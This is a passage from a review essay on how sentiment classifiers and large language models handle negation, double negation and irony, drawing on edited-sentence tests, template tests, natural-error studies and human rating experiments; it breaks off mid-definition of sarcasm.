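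The measure would produce this reversal even if the heads did not respond to "not". In the first prompt, a head's score is its support for "bad" minus its support for "good". In the second, it is the support for "good" minus the support for "bad". A head that favored "good" equally in both prompts would therefore switch from harmful to helpful. Showing that "not" changes what a head does would require comparing its support for "good" over "bad" in both prompts without switching the sign.

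The model can also complete the second prompt without understanding it, by repeating the adjective from the first sentence. The result for the label is more persuasive. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the layer 7 head and prompted GPT-2 to rewrite real review sentences with the opposite sentiment, its success rate rose from below 50% to above 90%. This shows that the head influences which sentiment GPT-2 writes, but it doesn't show how GPT-2 processes a sentence containing "not".

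### From facts to sentiment

The early steps of negation probably work the same way for facts and for sentiment words such as "good". Models copy information about "not" onto the word it applies to, and this doesn't seem to depend much on the word. Kletz and colleagues' Negator could mark verbs it had never seen, and the direction for "not" worked on sentences with very different verbs and adjectives.

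The later steps are harder to carry over to sentiment, because a factual negation often has a clear answer. A substance at room temperature that is not a gas must be a solid or a liquid, so a model that turns "not gas" into "solid" has done well. "Not good" covers a range, and people on average rate it as less negative than "bad". A model that turned "not good" into "bad" could therefore produce a wrong sentiment score, even though the same step counts as success on Zhou and colleagues' prompts.

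A model may also process common phrases differently. "Not bad" appears so often in English that a model could learn its meaning as a unit, as it would have to with an idiom like "never better". It can't do this for a rare phrase like "not an amphibian". A model might therefore score "not bad" correctly and fail on "not dreadful", even though the same mechanism should work for both.

The late layers tend to promote associated words, which could cause errors on negated phrases. If "good" attracts words like "great" in the way that "amphibian" attracts "frog", the model should score "not good" too positively and "not bad" too negatively, with both scores too close to that of the word without "not". Zhou and colleagues' method of cutting off late attention could test this. If the same mechanism is at work, the method should move both scores away from the original word's and closer to people's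 ratings.

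## What systems answer when a sentence is edited

Experiments on a model's vectors require access to its internals, which companies rarely give for commercial systems. Researchers can still compare a system's answers to a sentence and its edited version. They did this with sentiment systems before BERT existed and now do it with large language models.

### 99 pairs of film-review sentences

In the 2017 Build It Break It competition, some teams built sentiment systems and others wrote sentences to fool them. Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017) report in *Breaking NLP* that their team took lines from film reviews, edited each one slightly, and labelled both versions positive or negative. The competition's rules said a pair "broke" a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. The team's 99 pairs broke the six systems 72.6% of the time on average.

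Some edits change a sentence's grammar or word structure, for example by adding or removing a negation. Others change its meaning through words like "too", "enough" and "should", or change what the writer implies. The rest depend on knowledge of the world, such as how heavy a brick is.

| Kind of edit | Original | Edited version | Systems wrong on the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and word structure | "has not quite brought it off" (negative) | "has quite brought it off" (positive) | 4 of 6 |
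| Meaning | "too dumb to make the grade" (negative) | "dumb enough to make the grade" (positive) | 5 of 6 |
| Implication | "Russell is terrific" (positive) | "Russell is 'terrific'" (negative) | 6 of 6 |
| World knowledge | "light as a feather" (positive) | "light as a brick" (negative) | 5 of 6 |

The team put scare quotes around a word of praise in two pairs, and all six systems failed on both. The sentences in the "terrific" pair contain the same words, so a system that discards punctuation would treat them as identical. Adding quotation marks is also one of the few tiny edits that can make a sentence ironic.

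The "dumb" pair tests degree. Both versions contain the same evaluative word, and only "too" and "enough" show whether being dumb counts against the film. The positive label is debatable, though, because "dumb enough to make the grade" could easily be an insult to the whole genre. Another edit changes "could" to "should" in "could have been a family blockbuster", and the team labelled the result positive. Five systems gave a different label, and many people might agree with them, since "should have been" implies that the film was not one.

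In some of the breaks, the systems may therefore have read an odd sentence reasonably. Mahler and colleagues say they had no way to check how natural their edits sounded, and acknowledge that many people find "has quite brought it off" old-fashioned or pretentious.

Two very simple systems help put the 72.6% in context. A system that guessed at random between positive and negative would break on half the pairs. A system that ignored every edit would give both sentences in a pair the same label, so it would break on all 87 pairs in which the correct label changes and on none of the 12 in which it stays the same, a rate of 87.9%. The real systems' average is closer to the second rate.

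The scoring rule is flawed because it doesn't count a pair as broken if the system gets both sentences wrong. Two of the systems often seem to have answered "neutral", which was not one of the correct labels, so they got both sentences wrong and those pairs didn't count as broken. Both were among the least accurate of the six systems, yet one had the lowest break rate. A system that answered "neutral" to everything would have a break rate of zero. A fair score has to count pairs with two wrong answers as failures.

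Pairs whose label stays the same have a different problem, which is that a system can get both sentences right while ignoring the edit. Mahler and colleagues labelled both "This is one of the worst movies of the year" and "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" negative, and the pair broke no system. They recognised that a system could do this by reacting to "worst" and ignoring "not". A numerical score could have shown whether "not" made the second sentence any less negative.

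### Thousands of sentences from templates

Hand-written pairs are slow to produce. Mahler and colleagues struggled to write 100 from the 521 sentences available. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used templates to produce test sentences in bulk. Their method, CheckList, borrows from software testing and has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known answer, such as "The food is not poor".
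- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the verdict, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the score a known way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive.

For negation, the CheckList paper reported only minimum functionality tests. One template, "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", produces sentences like "I didn't love the food". Google's commercial sentiment system failed 76.4% of the tests built from this template.

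The table gives failure rates, in percent, for three commercial systems and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT. Ribeiro and colleagues trained both models further on the film-review sentences that Socher and colleagues had labelled.

| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion: "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
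| Negated negative word: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negated neutral word: "This aircraft is not private" | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negation far from a positive word: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

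"The food is not poor" has the same form as "This is not a bad movie", which the 2021 study of BERT plotted without comment. BERT passed 86.8% of the tests on sentences of this form, which accepted either "positive" or "neutral" as correct, so it usually did not treat "not" as just another negative word.

BERT did poorly on the two harder negation tests, but RoBERTa did much better, especially when the negation came at the end. The two models have the same basic design and had the same sentiment training, so the difference probably comes from their pretraining. A failure by BERT is therefore weak evidence about BERT-type models in general.

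The near-total failure on "not private" is weak evidence about how the models handle negation. BERT and RoBERTa were trained only on positive and negative labels, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Training without neutral labels does little to push probabilities into that range.

The rates also make the systems look worse than they would on typical tests, because Ribeiro and colleagues selected tests with high failure rates for the table. Sentences from one template are so alike that a rate of 100% may reflect one mistake repeated many times. Templates can also produce bad English, such as "It isn't a lousy customer service". K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multilingual CheckList* that a model may fail on a sentence simply because it is badly formed.

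Even so, the method helped the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial systems find many bugs it had not known about, although the team already had its own tests for negation. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team.

The strangest result is that BERT did well on negated sentences from real film reviews. Its accuracy on them was 91.5%, compared with 92.7% on all the sentences. A study of natural errors offers an explanation.

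### Sentences that every model got wrong

Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, collected sentences that classifiers got wrong instead of writing new ones. They trained four kinds of classifier, including BERT and a simple word-counting model, on six sets of labelled English sentences from reviews, news and social media, then kept only the test sentences that all four got wrong.

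The models disagreed with the human label on 1,113 sentences. In 277 of them, about a quarter, the human label was wrong, so the models may well have been right. Barnes and colleagues removed these and tagged the remaining 836 for 18 phenomena, and a sentence could have more than one tag. Mixed opinions came up in 185 sentences, negation in 97, words that strengthen an opinion ("super", "incredibly") in 79, sarcasm or irony in 58, and words that weaken an opinion ("kind of") in 13.

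To see what made negation difficult, Barnes and colleagues compared negated sentences that the models got right with ones they got wrong. The average distance between the negation and the opinion word was similar, at 2.5 words in the correct cases and 2.7 in the errors. This doesn't conflict with the CheckList result for distant negation, because "wouldn't" and "great" are ten words apart in the CheckList example, and natural sentences seldom have such a wide gap.

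The correctly classified cases and the errors differed in how often the negation affected the opinion. In "I have not read the book, but the film is wonderful", it doesn't. Negations of this kind made up 80% of the correctly classified cases but only 25% of the errors. Barnes and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negations.

If most negations in reviews don't change the opinion, a model can do well on reviews while mostly ignoring them, but not on templates where every negation matters. This would explain how BERT could get over 90% of natural negated sentences right and still fail simple templates.

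### Training on phrases

Barnes and colleagues also tested whether more detailed training would help. Socher and colleagues' film-review collection has labels for phrases as well as sentences, so a model can learn the sentiment of "not really funny" separately from the sentence around it. Training BERT on 155,019 labelled phrases instead of 8,544 sentences raised its accuracy on the collection's test sentences from 53.0% to 55.1%. The model chose among five labels, ranging from very negative to very positive.

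The gains on the difficult sentences were larger and less even:

| Sentences | Trained on sentences | Trained on phrases |
|---|---|---|
| All difficult sentences | 23.0% | 31.1% |
| Negation | 23.9% | 38.6% |
| Strengthening words | 13.9% | 31.9% |
| Weakening words | 7.7% | 23.1% |
| Irony | 20.8% | 18.8% |

The comparison is biased towards the phrase-trained model. Of the 836 sentences, 361 come from the film reviews, and Barnes and colleagues chose them because the sentence-trained BERT had failed on them, so its accuracy on those sentences is zero. Any new model would probably get a few of them right by luck.

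The bias should help about equally with every phenomenon, so the differences between rows are more trustworthy than the overall gain. The negation figures are consistent with a rise from 21 to 34 correct out of 88 sentences, and the irony figures with a drop from 10 to 9 out of 48. Phrase labels can teach a model what "not" does to "funny", but an ironic sentence often has no phrase whose label reveals the irony. The row for weakening words covers only 13 sentences, and the model's correct answers rose from one to three.

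*SentiBERT* (Yin, Meng and Chang, 2020) adds a component to BERT that combines phrases according to the sentence's grammar. Its accuracy on film-review phrases was 68.3%, against 64.5% for a BERT that averaged the vectors of the words in each phrase. The advantage grew as sentences contained more negation words. But sentences with several negation words also tend to be long and complicated, so the result can't isolate negation as an edited pair would.

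### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

All of these systems are from 2020 or earlier. Large language models can now label sentiment when prompted, without sentiment training. But the largest recent test of how they respond to an inserted "not" covers facts and reasoning rather than sentiment.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They took questions from six existing collections, some of them about images, and created up to four negated versions of each with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". A language model checked every negated question and rejected 17% as ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning beyond the negation. They used about half of the remaining 105,048 pairs for the final test.

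Yoon and colleagues scored only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation, and counted how often it gave a different answer to the negated version. Kim, Koo and Lim explain why this matters in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*. If a model can't name the capital of Spain, a wrong answer to the negated question could come from missing information or from how the model handles "not".

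| Model | Correct without negation | Of those, answer changed under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% |

Llama and OLMo were tested only on the four text collections, so their averages aren't strictly comparable with the others. In the remaining 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, the answer repeated what the question had just ruled out. The two commercial models did no better than the best open one. GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, but on a sample of one model's answers it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98% of judgments about repetition.

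When the models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases. They were more likely to repeat their original answer when they had been more confident in it. They also favoured certain substitutes, and repeated the original answer more often when it was already the favoured one. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer 34.2% of the time when the original was its favoured substitute and 53.2% of the time when it was not.

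Yoon and colleagues traced the failures to a correction that was too weak. In successful cases, attention from one head in Gemma 3-12B to the words that identify the answer ("Spain") fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. In failures, it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar shortfall, which persisted when they accepted several right answers per prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts still ranged only from 52.8% in Mistral to 64.2% in Qwen2.5.

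Questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" are peculiar, however, because they have countless correct answers and people almost never ask them. A model might answer as if "not" were a typing mistake. Testing people on the same questions would show how much of the failure rate comes from the wording.

### From capitals to opinions

These percentages probably overestimate how often models misjudge "not good". To label sentiment, a model chooses from two or three options and doesn't have to find a substitute answer. Models have also seen phrases like "not good" far more often than questions like these.

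The study does suggest that, if confidence works the same way for opinions, a model should be most likely to ignore "not" when the sentence without it is most clearly positive. It would then misread "not excellent" more often than "not decent". Kiritchenko and Mohammad's annotators lowered their ratings of strong words more than those of weak ones after a negator, so the model's errors would be largest where people's ratings change most.

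Training also reduced these failures. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on one collection of factual questions, with a method that required a bigger correction when the model had been more confident. On the five other collections, the share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and the model's average score on general tests fell by less than half a point.

Two standard training methods produced even more changed answers, but on the training collection's own test questions only 54% and 43% of the new answers were of the right type. The models had learned to change their answers in response to "not". A sentiment model could similarly learn to flip its prediction whenever "not" appears, and would then misclassify "not only good but brilliant".

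A model can also fail to change its answer for reasons unrelated to negation. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026) audits 16 models on 14 ethical scenarios, wording the same question in different ways for each. A consistent model that agrees someone "should" do something will disagree that they "should not", so its agreement rates for the two wordings should mirror each other. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the open-source models in the audit endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. But a model that tends to agree with any statement would also fail this test, even if it read every "not" correctly. Asking for a sentiment score avoids this problem because the model has no statement to agree with.

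### Large models on sentiment and degree

Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, conducted a modern counterpart to the study of natural errors. They had GPT-4o label 150,030 sentences and phrases from Socher and colleagues' film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Its labels matched people's ratings 70.7% of the time. In most disagreements, either GPT-4o or people chose "neutral". The labels were opposite in only 2,735 cases (1.8%), and in 2,505 of those GPT-4o chose "negative" where people had chosen "positive".

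The researchers then read 457 of the opposite verdicts and sorted them into two groups by cause. One group depended on context, such as whether a "childish" film is meant for children, and the other on language, including sarcasm and double negation. These constructions still cause some errors in a large model, but we can't tell from the errors alone how often the model gets the same constructions right.

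Some of the disagreements also look like human mistakes. The review phrase "Shrewd feminist fairy tale" has a human score of 0.39 out of 1, which counts as negative, while GPT-4o called it positive. At least three people rated each text, so one odd rating could decide the label.

Tests of degree words on recent models are rarer. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the instruction "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation", inserted ten words from "slightly" to "drastically", and recorded the share of time the model set. The ten words produced only five different typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%.

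The broad order was right, but the finer distinctions disappeared. Losing them may not be an error, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad's annotators often made no perceptible distinction between a word with a degree adverb and the word alone, and Tabach has no human answers for comparison. The answers also depended heavily on context. When the instruction gave the current share as 75%, all ten words led to 80%. The sentiment scale also has a ceiling, so a test of intensifiers should start from a word like "good" rather than "perfect".

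None of these recent studies applies the four-sentence design to a current large model, so evidence about how such models compose sentiment is still indirect.

### What edits and natural errors can each show

If changing only one word in a sentence changes a system's sentiment prediction, the edit must be responsible. Errors on natural sentences can seldom be traced to a single cause, because one sentence can contain a negation, a mixed opinion and a joke. Barnes and colleagues found, for instance, that sentences requiring world knowledge were often ironic as well.

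Errors on naturally occurring sentences are better evidence of what matters in practice than failures on template tests. In the film reviews that Ribeiro and colleagues used, 18% of sentences contained a negation, and BERT got 8.5% of those wrong, so negated sentences accounted for about 1.5 points of its 7.3% error rate. Perfect handling of negation would have raised BERT's accuracy on these reviews by at most 1.5 points, even though it failed up to 84.8% of the template tests for negated opinions.

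Both kinds of test have a selection problem. Mahler and colleagues wrote their sentences to fool systems, so their 72.6% does not estimate how often systems fail on ordinary edits. Barnes and colleagues kept only sentences that all four models got wrong, which leaves out errors that only some of them made.

Researchers can also edit natural sentences that a model misjudges. GPT-4o called "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie" negative, although people rated it 0.8 out of 1. The word "lie" may have caused the error, since Chen, Karimi and colleagues found in *To Labor is Not to Suffer* that five widely used large models tend to associate certain words with positive or negative sentiment even in neutral statements. Researchers could test this by replacing "lie" with "work". If GPT-4o then called the sentence positive, "lie" was the cause; otherwise, the cause is elsewhere in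 the sentence.

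## Does the double-negation failure hold up?

Chen and colleagues based their claim that BERT "fails at double negation" on one sentence, "I do not mean that movie is not good". They expected a positive reading because two negations cancel in logic. But English speakers often use two negatives when they don't want to say the positive thing outright. Someone who calls a film "not unenjoyable" usually recommends it less warmly than someone who calls it "enjoyable". So we need to settle what a double negative means to people before we can say what a model should have answered.

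### Why "not unhappy" isn't "happy"

Horn's *The Singular Square* explains the meaning of double negatives with Aristotle's distinction between contradictories and contraries. Contradictories, such as "odd" and "even" for whole numbers, leave nothing in between, so exactly one is true. Contraries, such as "black" and "white", can't both be true but can both be false, as with a grey shirt.

"Happy" and "unhappy" are contraries, because a person can be neither. "Not unhappy" rules out only the unhappy end of the scale, leaving both "happy" and the middle. As with "not bad", choosing the longer phrase suggests that the speaker means something weaker. Horn points out that "She was happy, or at least not unhappy" sounds normal, while "She was not unhappy, or at least happy" does not. This is because "at least" has to introduce the weaker claim.

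The same weakening occurs with contradictories, which have no middle ground between them. "Possible" and "impossible" are contradictories, so "not impossible" ought to mean "possible", yet people say "It's possible he can do it, or at least not impossible". Horn thinks speakers treat the inner negative as a contrary even when it isn't one, which creates a middle ground between it and the positive term. He quotes a novel whose narrator says of being tickled, "I didn't not like it", but replies "I wouldn't go that far" when asked if that means he liked it.

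This kind of understatement, in which a speaker denies the opposite of what they mean, is called litotes. It doesn't always weaken the sentiment. The Roman commentator Servius, whom Horn quotes, explained "it's no small matter" as meaning that something is a major matter. So no fixed rule for combining two negatives can give the right sentiment for every phrase.

### "Not bad", "not unhappy" and "I don't think it's not good"

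Researchers use "double negation" for phrases with different structures. The 2024 survey *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* uses it for "he is not too bad" and cites a study in which sentiment analysis classed such sentences as negative. But "not too bad" has only one negator, applied to a negative word, so a system that gets it wrong has a problem with ordinary negation, which the four-sentence design already tests. Hatua's "double negation" pairs for GPT-2 also have only one negator per sentence.

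The right score for "not bad" is also uncertain. Horn says it can mean "middling" or, when said with approval ("not bad at all!"), very good. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings, the average effect of a negator would move a word from -0.8 to almost exactly neutral.

"Not unhappy" has two negators, but one is a prefix, and a model may have learned "unhappy" as a single negative word. In that case, "not unhappy" is no harder than "not sad". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether a prefix or "not" expressed the negation. A good result on "not unhappy" is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles "not not happy". Researchers sometimes treat the prefix and "not" as interchangeable, as Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) did in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and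 Neural Retrievers* when they generated test documents in which "not" could replace a negative prefix.

"I don't think it's not good" has a "not" in each of its two clauses. Taken literally, it only denies that the speaker thinks the film is not good. But people take "I don't believe it'll snow" to mean "I believe it won't snow". In one explanation Horn describes, the listener assumes that the speaker has an opinion one way or the other, so denying one opinion implies the other. By this reasoning, "I don't think it's not good" means that the speaker rejects the description "not good". But listeners tend to hear "not good" as close to "bad", so the speaker may be saying only that the film isn't bad.

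Not every verb allows the shift. Horn notes that "know" never allows it and English "hope" usually doesn't. "Mean", the verb in the 2021 sentence, doesn't seem to allow it either, so the answer for that sentence is even less clear than for other sentences of its type.

### How people rate double negatives

Tessler and Franke (2020), in *Not unreasonable*, measured how people interpret these phrases. They showed a total of 995 online participants statements such as "William is not unhappy" and asked them to place William on a slider from the most unhappy person in the world to the most happy. The main experiment used 20 adjectives, including "happy", "honest" and "reliable".

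People placed "not unhappy" below "happy", as Horn's account implies. When participants rated each phrase on its own, "unhappy" and "not happy" got about the same rating. When they rated all the versions side by side, they put "unhappy" lowest, then "not happy", "not unhappy" and "happy". The meaning of a negated phrase thus depends partly on which other phrases the reader has just seen. Researchers collecting human ratings for a set of edited sentences will get different numbers if they show the sentences together than if they show them one at a time.

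The last experiment included "not not happy". Logic makes this identical to "happy", but people rated it far lower, and its average was indistinguishable from the middle of the scale. Individual ratings varied widely:

| Phrase | Below the middle | Near the middle | Above the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not unhappy" | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| "not not happy" | 27% | 20% | 53% |

These figures come from only 37 people, who saw five versions of each adjective together, which may have encouraged them to spread their ratings out. Still, if a test labelled "not not happy" as positive, nearly half of these ratings would count as mistakes. The pattern also appeared in the first experiment, with phrases that people do use. Most ratings of negated opposites were slightly positive, but a minority were slightly negative. Tessler and Franke suggest this may be due to politeness, since "not dishonest" can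 be a tactful way of saying that someone isn't quite honest.

### Rival explanations for a wrong answer

If a model labels "I don't think it's not good" as negative, there are at least five possible explanations, and each one predicts something different:

- The model can't apply negation twice. It should then handle single negations well and treat a double negation as if it were a single one.
- The construction is rare in the model's training text. A modest amount of training on examples should fix the problem, and the model should do better on familiar double negatives than on unfamiliar ones.
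- The sentence is long or odd. The model should do equally badly on sentences that are just as long and contain just as many negators, but in which the negations don't interact.
- The expected label is wrong. People should disagree with it too.
- The probe learned from other kinds of text. The same model should do better if the researcher reads its verdict in another way.

Tessler and Franke's ratings are good evidence that the label is sometimes the problem. The other explanations are easier to test on statements of fact than on sentiment, because a double negation in a statement of fact has only one sensible reading. Two studies used such statements.

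### ScoNe: counting only the negations that matter

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,202 sets of six examples. In each example, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a premise.

The sets pair a specific word with a more general one, such as "racehorse" and "horse". "The cowboy fell off a horse" doesn't imply "The cowboy fell off a racehorse", because it might have been another kind of horse. Negation reverses this, so "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" does imply "The cowboy did not fall off a racehorse". A second negation reverses it again. "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" means that he fell off one, which implies nothing about racehorses.

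The sets also contain negations that don't affect the answer. In one example, a cowboy who is not very old "was not proud that he fell off a horse". The sentence has two negators, but he still fell off. A model can't get all six examples right by looking for "not" or counting negators, because it has to work out which negations apply to the fall.

The researchers tested DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, after different kinds of training. They also tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows written instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would get 50%.

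| Negations in the sentence | DeBERTa, general training | DeBERTa, plus single negations | DeBERTa, plus single negations and ScoNe | InstructGPT, best prompt | Ignoring all negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 96.2 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| One, irrelevant | 86.0 | 87.5 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Two, both irrelevant | 81.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| One, relevant | 5.0 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 |
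| Two, only one relevant | 5.0 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 0 |
| Two, both relevant | 91.0 | 8.9 | 100 | 89 | 100 |

With general training, DeBERTa looked good at double negation (91.0%). It got single negations wrong 95% of the time, though, so it was ignoring "not" altogether, and two ignored negations give the same answer as two that cancel. InstructGPT's 89% on double negation is suspect for the same reason, since it did much worse when exactly one negation mattered. (For two negations with only one relevant, the paper's table has 43% and its text 48%.)

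The same problem arises for sentiment. A model that ignores both "not"s in "I don't think it's not good" will answer "positive" because of the word "good", and a test that expects the negations to cancel would mark that as correct. Getting a double negation right is evidence that a model handles negation only if it also gets the matching single negations right.

DeBERTa's results after training on single negations come closest to showing a real failure to apply negation twice. It got 100% of the single negations right but only 8.9% of the double ones, far below chance, so it was systematically treating two interacting negations as one. Length can't explain this, because it got 99.5% on similarly long sentences that also have two negators but where neither negation matters.

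The failure disappeared once training included the ScoNe examples. DeBERTa then got every test example right, including those with nouns it had not seen in that training. This type of model can therefore handle double negation, and its earlier failure came from what it had learned. However, the test sentences follow the same patterns as the training sentences. If many double negations begin with "There is no way that", DeBERTa could have learned the effect of that phrase rather than a general rule, and it might still fail on "I don't think it's not good".

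The training explanation is also the most plausible one for BERT's 2021 failure, since the probe was trained on film reviews, which would rarely have contained two interacting negations. But the ScoNe results can't show whether the failure came from BERT or from the probe, because training on ScoNe changed DeBERTa's weights, whereas the 2021 probe left BERT's unchanged.

The results for InstructGPT do show how much the way a question is asked can matter. The model also completed 74 sets of three unfinished stories written by She and colleagues. In one set, Glen is a fan of learning math, is not a fan, or "isn't just a fan", and then finds out that he has to take a calculus course. InstructGPT's endings fitted the story 92% of the time without examples in the prompt and 95% with four examples. When a single negation changed what should happen next, it succeeded 90% of the time without examples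 and 100% with them, compared with 69% on the logical questions. The researchers judged the endings themselves, and the stories contain no double negations, so this is evidence only that a model can understand "not" and still fail a test that asks about it in an unfamiliar format.

### The farmer's cow

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, tested double negation through pronouns. After "The farmer owned a cow", a speaker can continue with "It was away on the meadow". That continuation makes no sense after "The farmer didn't own a cow", because there is no cow for "it" to refer to, but it makes sense again after "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow". Unlike being happy, owning a cow has no middle ground, so the two negations should cancel.

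They made 32 sets of sentences like these and measured the probability six language models gave the continuation after each opening. Four were Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and two were older GPT models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. All six gave the continuation a higher probability after "owned a cow" than after "didn't own a cow". But three struggled to give it a higher probability after the double negation than after the single one, and the two largest Llama models gave it a higher probability after the single one, which is the wrong way round.

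For comparison, the researchers asked 104 people to choose the more acceptable of two versions, and 85 of them passed an attention check. People reliably preferred the double negation to the single one, though less often than they preferred the plain statement to the single negation. Some of the difficulty is therefore in the sentences themselves, since "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" is awkward.

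The models may have failed because of this awkwardness. To check, the researchers began the continuation with "in fact", which makes it flow better after a double negation: "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow. In fact, it was just away on the meadow." Most of the models then correctly preferred the double negation to the single one.

Adding "in fact" also ruined the easy comparison. All six models now gave the continuation a higher probability after "didn't own a cow" than after "owned a cow", while people's preferences stayed the same with or without the phrase. The researchers' explanation is that "in fact" often occurs near double negations in ordinary text, so it raises the probability of the continuation there and seems out of place after a plain statement. If so, the improvement on double negation comes from which words tend to occur together, and testing only double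 negations would have made it look like understanding.

The explanation also weakens the original finding, because if two words can change the models' predictions this much, the first failure may reflect word associations too. "It was not the case that" is a formal phrase, and the models may assign a higher probability to something other than a cow on a meadow after it. The study is good evidence that these six models don't track double negation consistently, but weak evidence about why. The researchers did not test stronger models such as GPT-4o, because OpenAI's interface did not provide the word probabilities the method needs.

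### Falling losses

Some reports that double negatives mislead sentiment models concern financial news. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) found that rewording financial sentences with GPT-4o often changed how two specialised sentiment models, FinBERT and FinGPT, classified them. A later review by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, covers the 2026 journal version and lists "double negatives" among the models' three main weaknesses.

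The examples are phrases such as "narrowed its net loss", in which a word for a decrease applies to something bad, and they contain no negators. According to the review, FinBERT correctly labels the wording with "narrowed" as positive, but changes the label to negative if "fell" replaces "narrowed", even though a loss that fell is just as good as one that narrowed.

"Loss fell" is structured like "not bad". A model that adds up fixed word scores gets "profit rose" and "profit fell" right, but it scores "loss fell" as negative because both words are negative. FinBERT handles "narrowed" correctly, which suggests it has learned how certain phrases work without learning that a falling loss is good news in general. This fits the explanation that models fail on rare constructions, but it isn't evidence about sentences with two "not"s.

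The overall figures don't estimate how often double negatives cause errors either. FinBERT's accuracy on sentences from its training collection dropped from 97.2% to 71.0% after rewording. The attack generated 25 versions of each sentence, picked those least familiar to FinBERT, and relied on GPT-4o to check that the sentiment was unchanged. Ordinary rewording would lower accuracy less, and some of the "errors" may be cases where GPT-4o did change the sentiment.

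### Stronger and newer models

The models that failed in these tests are small, old or specialised. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests stronger ones, but on reasoning problems rather than sentiment. Most models with more than 90% overall accuracy handled negation reliably. The main exception was GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell to chance or below on three kinds of argument involving negation without worked examples in the prompt. The top models weren't systematically less accurate on arguments with more than three premises, which is another reason to doubt that length alone explains failures on double negation.

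Recent studies of negation in large models mostly leave out double negation. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses only sentences with one negation to keep the tests simple. Yoon and colleagues inserted one negator into each question, and Zhou and colleagues studied phrases with a single "not". Messerschmidt and colleagues found double negations among GPT-4o's errors but gave no failure rate. Published tests of how the strongest models of 2026 handle double negation in sentiment are hard to find.

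Research on single negation suggests that models may not handle double negation automatically. Yoon and colleagues found that models respond to "not" by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favored alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" in place of "Madrid". If models treat "good" the same way, they have to apply the second "not" to the result of the first, because suppressing "good" twice doesn't bring it back. DeBERTa learned to do this, or something equivalent, on ScoNe's sentences, so it would be surprising if much larger models could not. That doesn't show that they do so reliably for opinions, and a model that scored "I don't think it's not good" as high as "It's good" would be following logic more closely than most readers do.

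## Irony and satire

A researcher can test negation by adding "not" to a sentence, because that word changes the meaning. Irony means saying one thing and meaning another, often the opposite, and no word in the sentence may mark it. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, that "Yeah, right" can express honest agreement or scorn. The words are the same either way, so a one-word edit can't isolate the irony.

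Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, give a definition of sarcasm that makes the difficulty clear. A text u is sarcastic if:

sign(literal(u)) ≠ sign(expected(situation))

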